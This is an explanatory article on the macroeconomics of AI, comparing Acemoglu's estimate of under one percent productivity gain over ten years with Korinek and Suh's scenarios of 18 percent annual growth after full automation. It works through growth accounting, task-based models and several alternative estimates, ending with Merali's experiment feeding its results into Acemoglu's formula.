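# Acemoglu's macroeconomics of AI and the Korinek and Suh model: modest or explosive growth from automation

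## The two forecasts and the economics needed to compare them

The macroeconomics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how AI changes economy-wide quantities such as national output, productivity, wages and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. Forecasts differ widely. In one 2024 paper, the total gain to US productivity over ten years is below one percent; in another from the same year, output grows by 18 percent every year under certain conditions. Yet the two papers use mostly the same framework. Both model the economy as a set of tasks, which are units of work that either a person or a machine performs, and automation as a shift of tasks from labour to capital, which includes software and computing power.

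The low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is roughly how well an economy uses its labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent in the United States over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. He argued that 0.66 percent was probably too high because the early evidence came from tasks that AI learns easily, and he lowered the ceiling to 0.53 percent. Before that correction, he put the gain in gross domestic product (GDP) at 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. The paper first appeared as a working paper in 2024, and *Economic Policy* published it online that October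 and in print in 2025.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect output and wages. They define AGI as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. They simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", some tasks always remain beyond the reach of machines, and output grows at about 2 percent a year while wages rise with it. In the scenario where AI masters the last human task after 20 years, wages collapse and growth settles at 18 percent a year. A faster scenario has the same outcome after five years. Korinek and Suh released the study through the National Bureau of Economic Research in March 2024 and have since revised it. Korinek's profile at the Darden School of Business still listed it as a working paper in August 2026.

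Acemoglu's introduction mentions experts who think AGI could be around the corner, and his first footnote cites Korinek and Suh as an example. He reads them as predicting GDP growth of 100 percent over the next ten years in their baseline case, and as considering much more, "such as a 300% increase in GDP", in their aggressive case. His own figure for GDP growth is about 1 percent.

### Output, inputs and productivity

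GDP is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year, and all of it becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Acemoglu puts the US capital share at about 0.4, while Korinek and Suh start their simulations from a labour share of 66 percent. These shares depend on which part of the economy one measures, and they change over time. Workers received 54.1 percent of US nonfarm business output in early 2026, down from 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

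These shares are the weights in growth accounting, the standard method for dividing growth among its sources:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

The weights depend on the assumption that firms compete and therefore pay for each unit of capital what an additional unit would add to output. If capital earns 40 percent of income, a 1 percent increase in capital then raises output by 0.4 percent.

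In 2025, for example, output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent, capital input by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). With a capital share of 0.4, capital accounts for 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.1 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.7 points. That leaves about 0.8 points, which matches the Bureau's figure for TFP growth. Economists calculate TFP as this remainder because they can't observe it directly, so the notes to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe it as a joint measure of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources.

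Acemoglu holds the quantity of labour fixed, so output growth equals TFP growth plus the capital share times capital growth. If AI makes investment more attractive, the capital stock also grows, which is why his GDP figure exceeds his TFP figure. He warns against counting the difference as a benefit, since households consume less to fund the extra investment.

Once AI does all the work in the Korinek and Suh economy, capital grows at 18 percent a year and its share of income approaches one. The same equation then attributes all of the 18 percent output growth to capital and none to TFP. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a TFP figure and their 18 percent is an output figure, so his GDP figure is the better one to compare with theirs.

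### The economy as a set of tasks

The standard growth model of the twentieth century does not include tasks. As Korinek (2024) summarises it in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where K is all capital, L is all labour and A is the level of technology. Technological progress, such as a better machine, raises A and makes the existing mix of people and equipment more productive. Nothing in the formula represents a machine taking over a job.

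Joseph Zeira added that possibility in *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1995), which modelled the adoption of technology as the replacement of workers by machines that do the same job. The version published three years later under the same title (Zeira 1998) studied innovations that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital, and so are not profitable everywhere. To explain why some countries are so much richer than others, Zeira argued that only countries with high productivity adopt such innovations, which then widens their lead.

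From 2018 onward Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the idea into a general framework, which Acemoglu's AI paper applies. The framework places all tasks on a line, ordered by how good people are at them relative to machines. Capital performs the tasks below a threshold on the line, labour performs those above it, and automation moves the threshold up. Firms set the threshold by comparing costs, so people keep a task that a machine could do as long as they do it more cheaply. New technology sometimes also lengthens the line by creating tasks, which in the framework bring work back to people.

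Korinek and Suh place themselves in the same tradition, citing both Zeira and Acemoglu and Restrepo, but say they are interested in what happens close to full automation. They order tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do. It grows exponentially, much as chip performance doubles about every two years under Moore's law. Φ is the automated share, the fraction of tasks below the index.

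Korinek and Suh also define tasks more narrowly than Acemoglu does. He uses estimates for the kind of activity listed in a job description, while their tasks are "atomistic", the elementary mental operations that make up such activities. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into recalling theories, putting slides together, decoding a student's question and reading the faces in the room. At this level, no new tasks ever appear. Korinek and Suh say that when companies began to hire prompt engineers, they recombined operations that people had always performed, such as drafting, reading and evaluating. Full automation would therefore extend to future jobs, since a machine that could do every atomistic task could also do any job made out of them.

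Both models treat a single task the same way. Its output is the labour assigned to it times labour's productivity there, plus the capital assigned to it times capital's productivity there. A machine can therefore completely replace a person in any task it can do. People remain valuable because of how the tasks combine.

### How tasks combine

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose an office sells finished reports, and each report takes two tasks, drafting and checking. Let $y_1$ be the amount of drafting and $y_2$ the amount of checking, with equal weights. The formula in both papers then becomes

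$$Y=\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At the start the office does one unit of each and output is 1. Then software multiplies the drafting while checking stays at one unit. The effect on output depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Drafting × 10 | Drafting × 100 | Unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
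| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below one, economists call the tasks gross complements, and the scarcer task caps output. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in drafting does not quite double output, and an infinite increase would add almost nothing more. Checking has become a bottleneck, a task or input that AI cannot supply and that limits total output.

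The office could move its drafter to checking. That gives two units of checking and raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4, but output still cannot pass 4 however good the software becomes at drafting. If the software can both draft and check, the ceiling disappears, because ten times as much of both tasks gives ten times the output, whatever the value of σ.

Both papers set σ at 0.5 in their numerical work. Acemoglu takes the value from an empirical estimate by the economist Anders Humlum, and Korinek and Suh describe it as standard in the literature. The gap between their results therefore doesn't come from different assumptions about how easily tasks replace each other. In the office example, Acemoglu studies what happens when drafting gets somewhat cheaper, while Korinek and Suh study what happens as machines take over the last of the checking.

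### Putting the claims on one scale

Some of the figures so far are ten-year totals and others are yearly rates. A total gain of $x$ over ten years corresponds to a yearly rate of $(1+x)^{1/10}-1$. For example, an increase of 300 percent quadruples output, so the yearly rate is $4^{1/10}-1$, or 14.9 percent.

| Claim | Total over ten years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: TFP gain from AI | 0.66% | 0.07% |
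| Acemoglu: GDP gain from AI | 0.93–1.16% | 0.09–0.12% |
| Korinek and Suh: business as usual | 22% | 2% |
| Acemoglu's reading of their baseline | 100% | 7.2% |
| Acemoglu's reading of their aggressive case | 300% | 14.9% |
| Korinek and Suh: after full automation | 423% | 18% |

Acemoglu's two rows show only the growth that AI adds to what would have happened anyway, while the other rows show total growth. Subtracting roughly 2 percentage points from each of the last three rates makes the comparison fair but hardly narrows the gap.

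Output growing at 18 percent a year doubles in a little over four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Economists who write about explosive growth often set the threshold at about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present growth rate of the world economy, and none of the rates in the table reaches it. But 18 percent a year is explosive in the looser sense of growth several times faster than an advanced economy has sustained. At the other end, 0.07 percent a year is about a twelfth of average TFP growth in private nonfarm business, which was 0.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A*. TFP growth also varies widely from year to year. In FRED's data, TFP rose by 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 percent in 2022.

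### An estimate and a set of scenarios

In the footnote, Acemoglu uses the verb "predict", which is too strong for what Korinek and Suh did. They took their dates for AGI, 20 years and five years, from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark in May 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away, and worked out what would follow. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek (2023) described the charted results as "an illustration of possibilities rather than as a precise prediction". He gave business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years a probability of more than 10 percent each. That commits him to very little, since business as usual could still have a probability of almost 80 percent.

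Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI on the US economy within about ten years, using evidence available in 2024 on which tasks AI could do and how much it saved. He left out the possibility that AI transforms science itself, because large advances of that sort seemed unlikely within the decade. He also called forecasts in this area extremely difficult and some of his own inputs speculative. He did not argue that an economy with AGI would grow slowly.

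Both papers could therefore be right. If AI takes over a modest set of tasks by 2034 and the rest some decades later, Acemoglu's estimate can hold for his ten years and the Korinek and Suh model can describe what comes afterwards. But they cannot both describe the same decade. On Acemoglu's reading of the baseline, output has already doubled by the tenth year, so an economy on that path would exceed his estimate while AGI was still ten years away.

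## How Acemoglu arrives at less than one percent in ten years

Acemoglu gets his estimate by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects within ten years by the average saving on that work. He takes both numbers from studies that other researchers had published by early 2024, and he uses Hulten's theorem to justify multiplying them.

In his model AI can raise productivity through four channels:

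- Automation: AI takes over tasks that people used to do, such as summarising text or classifying data, and does them more cheaply.
- Task complementarity: AI makes people more productive in tasks they keep. It may give them better information, or it may do part of a task so that they can specialise in the rest.
- Deepening of automation: AI improves work that machines already do, such as an automated security check on a computer network.
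- New tasks: AI makes possible work that nobody did before.

The 0.66 percent estimate covers only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out the deepening of automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He treats new tasks separately and estimates the effects of only the harmful ones.

### Hulten's theorem

The theorem goes back to a 1978 paper by the economist Charles Hulten. It applies to an economy with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. GDP is then the sum of what all the tasks produce, valued at their prices:

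$$Y=\sum_i p_i\,y_i$$

Suppose AI lets the same workers and machines produce slightly more of some tasks. At unchanged prices, GDP rises by the extra output of each task times its price. Dividing by GDP turns this into percentages:

$$\frac{dY}{Y}=\sum_i \frac{p_i y_i}{Y}\times\frac{dy_i}{y_i}$$

The first fraction is the task's share of GDP and the second is the percentage gain in that task. Labour and capital haven't changed, so the whole increase counts as TFP. For small changes, a 1 percent gain in productivity is the same thing as a 1 percent cost saving, and Acemoglu uses the terms interchangeably. If AI affects only some tasks, the sum shortens to

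TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

This derivation leaves every worker and machine in place, although firms would surely move some of them when one task gets easier. It can ignore those moves because firms in a competitive economy have already placed their workers where they add the most value. The last hour of work adds the same value in every task, because otherwise a firm could profit by moving somebody. Shifting an hour between tasks therefore loses about as much as it gains. AI opens a gap in that value between tasks, but a small improvement opens a small gap and moves few hours, and the benefit from moving them is roughly the product of those two small numbers.

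Suppose the office in the earlier example has two workers, one drafting and one checking, with σ at 0.5, and software makes drafting 10 percent more productive. Drafting accounts for half the value of a report, so the theorem gives a 5 percent rise in output. The actual rise is 4.76 percent if both workers divide their time as before, and 4.82 percent if they shift a little time from drafting to checking, so reallocation adds 0.06 percentage points. With a 1 percent improvement in drafting, it adds only 0.0006 points. The gain from reallocation is roughly proportional to the square of the improvement, so it grows quickly as improvements get larger.

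The elasticity of substitution does not appear in the formula, so Acemoglu's TFP estimate would be the same whatever value the elasticity took. He does need it for his results on investment and wages.

### The share of work that AI affects

For the first number, Acemoglu began with *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would let a worker do each task much faster at the same quality. They judged that a language model alone would speed up about 15 percent of all tasks this much, and that adding such software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. These judgements concern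 technical possibility, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

Acemoglu used a more detailed index from the same project, in which GPT-4 estimated, in steps of 25 percent, how much of each task AI could affect. He counted tasks rated 50 percent or below as zero, which left 4,089 exposed tasks. Then he weighted occupations by their total pay in 2019 to 2022. Exposed work came to 20 percent of US pay, and he took that as its share of GDP.

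An exposed task may still be cheaper to leave to people, so Acemoglu used a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 vision tasks, such as checking that a tray contains the required items. They surveyed people who knew the jobs to find out how accurate a system would have to be, estimated what it would cost, and compared that with the wages it would replace. In their bakery example, five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the check would save $14,000 a year, but the study's standard estimate for engineering alone is $1.77 million upfront plus $243,000 a year. Across US businesses, 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm could profitably automate.

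Multiplying the two shares gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP. Acemoglu admits that applying the vision figure to all exposed tasks is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no comparable source for other kinds of AI. This is probably the weakest step in the calculation, because the vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of US pay and he extends the result to tasks that account for 20 percent.

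Acemoglu also describes the 23 percent as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at "today's costs". Their projections for later years depend on how fast systems get cheaper. If costs halved every year, firms could profitably automate half of vision work, measured by pay, by 2026, but if costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

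The figure also assumes that each firm builds its own system. If a single system could do a task for the whole economy, tasks that account for 88 percent of vision pay would already be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that many vendors could reach that scale soon, since selling to thousands of firms is slow and the firms may not want to share their data. But they noted that language models carry over from one context to another much better than vision models. A general chatbot that a vendor sells to many firms looks more like the shared system than like the bakery's camera, so 23 percent may well be too low for language tasks. Many of those tasks still require firm-specific knowledge, however.

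Several of the same researchers have since revised the vision estimate. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allowed firms to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. They found that automation would be cost-effective for about 11 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks when firms act alone, and for a much larger share when one system serves the whole economy. The firm-level figure is about half the one Acemoglu used, but the result depends even more clearly on who builds the system and for how many customers.

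### The saving on each task

Acemoglu's second number comes from experiments in which some workers had an AI tool and others did not. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited white-collar workers online and gave them writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40 percent faster, and their work scored 18 percent higher for quality. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer service company that introduced a custom AI assistant. Staff with the assistant resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster, with no significant change in quality, but the best fifth did not improve.

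Acemoglu averaged the two gains in speed to get 27 percent and treated this as a saving in labour cost. He ignored the changes in quality. The experiments do not separate work the AI took over from work it helped people do better, so the 27 percent includes both automation and task complementarity.

Labour is only part of what a task costs, because the employer also pays for buildings, equipment and other capital. Acemoglu calculated that labour's average share of costs across 14 industries was 53.5 percent, giving more weight to industries with more exposed work. The saving in total cost is therefore 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent.

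| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | Eloundou and colleagues, weighted by pay |
| Portion that pays to automate | 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, computer vision only |
| Affected tasks, share of GDP | 4.6% | 0.20 × 0.23 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | average of 40% and 14% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | US industry accounts |
| Saving in total cost | 14.4% | 0.27 × 0.535 |
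| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 0.046 × 0.144 |

Acemoglu's estimate is low because of its inputs, above all the assumption that AI affects less than a twentieth of the economy. The approximation in Hulten's theorem is not the cause, since the full formula for combining tasks gives 0.69 percent with the same 4.6 and 14.4 percent and σ at 0.5. The inputs all date from before 2025. The savings are based on the evidence Acemoglu had, from tools of the ChatGPT-3.5 generation, so they don't reflect what AI can do in late 2026.

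Acemoglu tried two less cautious versions of his estimate. One adds an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. This raises the average saving in labour cost to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. He left the experiment out of the main estimate because Copilot had been trained on exactly that kind of problem. The other version assumes that the cost of AI systems falls by 10 percent a year, which makes automation profitable for 30 percent of exposed tasks and raises the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. He considers that rate of decline aggressive, since cheaper chips do not make programming or data cheaper. But it seems right for a ten-year estimate to allow for some decline, because its starting figure reflects costs at the time of the study. He does not combine the two changes,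 but doing so would give a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent.

The abstract of Acemoglu's April 2024 draft gave a TFP gain of 0.71 percent, which became 0.66 percent in the published version. Walsh's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *A new look at the economics of AI*, rounds the TFP gain to 0.7 percent and gives a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent, with a maximum of 1.8 percent.

Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent a likely upper bound and gives three reasons. First, few firms had invested in AI. Earlier work he co-authored found that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had done so in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Second, new technology forces firms to reorganise, which costs money and delays the benefits. He cites a prediction by Jeremy Greenwood and Mehmet Yorukoglu that digital technologies would show little gain for at least 20 years. Third, the experiments tested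 tasks that suit AI especially well, and this is the only reason for which he adjusts the estimate. The bound is a judgement, not a mathematical limit, since some of his own versions of the estimate give 0.9 percent.

### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

In Acemoglu's terms, a task is easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Examples include boiling an egg and resetting the password of someone locked out of a system. An AI system can learn from the results because it is obvious afterwards whether the egg came out right or the correct person got in. It can also learn from the people who do the task best, since the same measure can be used to identify them. Some tasks that are easy in this sense, including some programming, still require a lot of skill from a person.

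Hard-to-learn tasks lack one or both of these features. Acemoglu's example is finding the cause of a persistent cough. The diagnosis depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and there is no large, reliable collection of correct diagnoses and successful treatments, so an AI system must learn mostly from what doctors do. Without a good measure of success, it can't identify which doctors to copy, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor.

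The argument is a reason to expect little improvement in quality. It is less persuasive on cost, because a system that matched the average doctor at a fraction of the price would save a lot of money. However, Acemoglu adds that slow learning would delay any use of AI in such tasks, and he limits his claim to the next ten years.

Acemoglu and a research assistant divided the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard ones, starting by classifying the verbs in the task descriptions. They counted "compute", "transcribe" and "draft" as easy, and "diagnose", "advise" and "care" as hard. They classified broader categories of work in the same way and used software to group tasks by the words in their descriptions. They then labelled 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels for all the others. The model gave "maintaining equipment service records" a 98 percent chance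 of being easy and interviewing credit card applicants about 10 percent. It gave writing up climate research a 67 percent chance, which Acemoglu thinks understates the difficulty.

Weighted by pay, 73 percent of exposed work came out as easy. That is 3.3 percent of GDP, with 1.3 percent left for the hard tasks. For easy tasks he kept the saving of 27 percent of labour cost. For hard tasks he had no data, so he assumed 7 percent, half of what the customer service staff achieved and about a quarter of the saving on easy tasks. After the same adjustment for labour's share, the total savings are 14.4 and 3.7 percent:

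TFP gain = (0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.53 percent

Nearly all of this, about 0.48 percentage points, comes from the easy tasks, so the guess about hard tasks has a limited effect on the result. The result would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and would return to 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy tasks.

### From productivity to GDP

The GDP gain depends on how strongly investment responds to the higher productivity. Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows at the same rate as GDP. For the private business sector he uses a capital share of 0.43, so the growth-accounting equation becomes

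GDP gain = TFP gain + 0.43 × GDP gain

Solving for the GDP gain means dividing the TFP gain by 0.57. The 0.66 percent turns into 1.16 percent and the 0.53 percent into 0.93 percent. (The paper's introduction has 0.90 for the lower figure.)

He considers this modest investment response reasonable because firms that use generative AI do not seem to need much new equipment. He explicitly excludes spending by the companies that design and train the models. In his model, better machines also need not lead to many more machines. With σ at 0.5, when machines improve at a task they already do, firms can get by with less capital for it, so capital in those tasks grows no faster than output. Newly automated tasks do require new capital, but he estimates that there are few of them.

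A second calculation allows for a larger investment boom. It uses a model with 49 industries and 500 groups of workers that Acemoglu and Restrepo built to study earlier automation. Acemoglu also uses this model for his wage results. Capital now grows faster than GDP, and the gain is 1.40 percent with the adjustment for hard tasks and 1.56 percent without it. He regards these figures as upper bounds too, because the calculation assumes that all the investment happens within ten years and that investors do not demand higher returns to finance it.

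### New tasks that do harm

GDP counts whatever people pay for, including things that leave them worse off overall. Acemoglu's examples of such "bad" new tasks are deepfakes, misleading digital advertising, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks. He defines welfare as consumption minus the harm these activities cause, so a new task can raise GDP while lowering welfare.

To roughly gauge the harm, he used a social media experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else stayed on. The average for the two platforms was $53. But the same students would have paid an average of $19 a month to have everyone in their network, themselves included, leave. They wanted to be on the platforms because others were, but would have preferred that nobody was. Acemoglu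 reasons that if a company could collect the full $53, that revenue would come with $19 of net harm, or 36 cents per dollar.

He then added up revenue that might come from activities of this kind. Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X together took in about $460 billion, which is 1.64 percent of US GDP. Spending on computer security was another 0.28 percent, and he assumed that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders. The total is about 2 percent of GDP. If AI created new business on that scale, GDP would appear to rise by 2 percent while welfare fell by 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.72 percent. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.072 percent.)

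Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative, and it is best read as an illustration. Much of Alphabet's revenue comes from search advertising, which he concedes may be largely harmless. The Meta and Alphabet figures also cover worldwide sales, although he compares them with US GDP. He assumes that AI will add harmful activity equal to the existing revenue of these industries, and does not estimate the amount. He does not include the 2 percent in his GDP forecast or subtract the 0.72 percent from anything.

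### Faster science and useful new tasks

The two omissions that could raise the estimate most are scientific discovery and new tasks of real value. Acemoglu mentions Google DeepMind's advances in predicting how proteins fold and in finding new crystal structures. But he expected no large effect within the decade, so he holds constant the model's terms for economy-wide productivity and for the general productivity of capital. He offers little evidence for that timing, although he knew how much the estimate depended on it. Walsh quotes him as naming only two changes that would make a considerable difference to the estimate: AI affecting a larger fraction of tasks, and AI becoming better at discovering things such as new materials and drugs.

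Acemoglu accepts that useful new tasks could add more than the cost savings in existing ones, as new products did after electricity and the internet arrived. He leaves new tasks out of his estimate partly because they are hard to measure, and the studies of exposure cover only existing tasks. The AI industry was concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, so he did not expect many good new tasks to appear quickly. He also thought that better outcomes might require new institutions and regulation.

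An effect that is hard to measure may still be large, so the case for leaving these tasks out depends mostly on the claim about the industry's priorities. Acemoglu believed that generative AI could bring much larger gains if developers concentrated on giving reliable, specific information to skilled workers such as electricians, nurses and teachers. An electrician could then fix an unfamiliar fault that now requires a specialist. Acemoglu left these gains out because he saw no sign in 2024 that developers were moving in that direction.

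## What other inputs do to the same formula

Acemoglu's formula multiplies a few fractions, so moderate changes to each can produce a very different result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024), with inputs based on their own reading of the research. Their median estimate was a TFP gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is the gain over a decade, so their result is about ten times his.

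The inputs appear side by side in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison that its makers last updated in November 2026:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Portion that pays to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
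| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

When the gap is measured in logarithms, so that the contributions add up, the exposed share accounts for almost half of it, the portion that is profitable to automate for a third, and the cost saving for about a sixth, while labour's share hardly matters. The 57 percent figure for labour's share seems to come from Acemoglu's first draft, because multiplying it by his other three inputs gives that draft's 0.71 percent.

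An exposed share of 60 percent is high. Eloundou and colleagues gave 47 to 56 percent for language models with additional software. It is easier to defend the assumption that 50 percent of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, because Svanberg and colleagues projected about that share for computer vision by 2026 if costs halved every year. The 40 percent saving equals what writers achieved in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and is well above the customer service result that Acemoglu averaged with it.

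Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, as Acemoglu does, but puts the exposed share of labour income at 40 percent, about twice his figure. Part of the difference may come from how each treats tasks rated at exactly 50 percent. Acemoglu counted them as unexposed, while Penn Wharton Budget Model set to zero only tasks rated below 50 percent. Many tasks may be rated exactly 50 percent, since Acemoglu's ratings move in steps of 25 points.

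Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate that does not use tasks. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, they explain that it draws a parallel between AI and past technological revolutions. It gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 8 to 14 percent over a decade. Its advantage over the formula is that the historical record includes the new products and reorganised firms that followed earlier inventions. But it uses no evidence about AI, so its accuracy depends on how closely AI resembles those earlier technologies. Both estimates leave out the use of AI to produce ideas.

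Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 2.5 to 6 percent over ten years. This range lies between the two task-based results. They first predicted each sector's gain from its exposure to AI, the likely speed of adoption and the savings found in studies of single tasks. Then they combined the sectors in a model of the whole economy, in which industries buy from each other and workers can change industries.

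The sectors matter because of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose AI makes software and accounting much cheaper but does little for nursing or construction. Customers want only so much more accounting, so its price falls and it shrinks as a share of spending. Nursing and construction then make up more of the economy, and their slow productivity growth pulls down average productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula holds each sector's share fixed, which is reasonable for a gain of 0.66 percent but less so for the larger gains in other estimates.

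### Time saved in Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses a sample of 100,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. By its estimates, the tasks would take a person about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of the time. The saving was 90 percent for healthcare assistance and 56 percent for hardware problems. Anthropic extrapolated these results to the whole economy and calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade, which would double the growth rate since 2019.

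Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it rises by more than TFP if investment also gives workers more capital. With a capital share of 0.4 and capital growing as fast as output, 1.8 points of labour productivity corresponds to about 1.1 points of TFP, which is still about 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

*AI Economics* (2026), an economist's blog post, attributes the gap to the time saved. Acemoglu asked which tasks AI could do in principle and Anthropic looked at the tasks people actually use Claude for, yet both arrived at roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages. The post leaves out another large difference. Acemoglu cuts his estimate to exclude work that would not be profitable to automate, while the 1.8 points depend on broad adoption. Raising his saving from 27 to 80 percent triples his result, and dropping the cut more than quadruples it.

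The 80 percent figure rests on a model's estimates of how long people would have taken, because nobody timed the tasks. People also probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect the most help. Anthropic warned that the figures leave out time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer, and so may overstate the gain.

Anthropic later adjusted its productivity estimate to account for tasks at which Claude fails. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks of under an hour and about 45 percent of tasks of over five hours when customers' software sent the requests. It did better on long tasks in the chat application, where users can correct it along the way. The adjustment cut the estimate roughly in half, to about 1.0 point a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. *AI Economics* gives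 the range of Anthropic's estimates as 0.7 to 1.8 points.

The corrected 1.0 point of labour productivity corresponds to about 0.6 points of TFP a year, which is at the top of the OECD range and close to Aghion and Bunel's result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates use the same kind of formula and some of the same studies.

### An experiment with 13 models

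Yale economist Ali Merali measured the saving directly in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific, and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and making presentation slides. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

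Participants with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute before bonuses, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. If the higher earnings reflect only speed, tasks took about 45 percent less time, a time saving well above Acemoglu's 27 percent. The gain depended heavily on the kind of work. Merali separated analysis and writing from "agentic" tasks, which require several steps with other tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Before bonuses, the gain was 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing, but 18 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on agentic tasks. The models ran in a plain chat window with little access to tools, so this result does not apply to the agents of late 2026.

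Newer models cut the time per task by about 8 percent for each later year of release, without improving the quality of what people handed in. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 on their own, but people who used AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because users of the best models made the output worse. A firm that used such a model without a person might therefore gain more than the experiment suggests, at least on short tasks with clear instructions.

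Merali then put the results into Acemoglu's formula. He assumed that the 8 percent trend would continue and used its value after five years to represent the decade. Workers with AI would then be 175 percent more productive than workers without it. He kept an exposed share of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, and assumed that automating exposed work always pays because running a model costs little compared with a professional's wages:

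0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year

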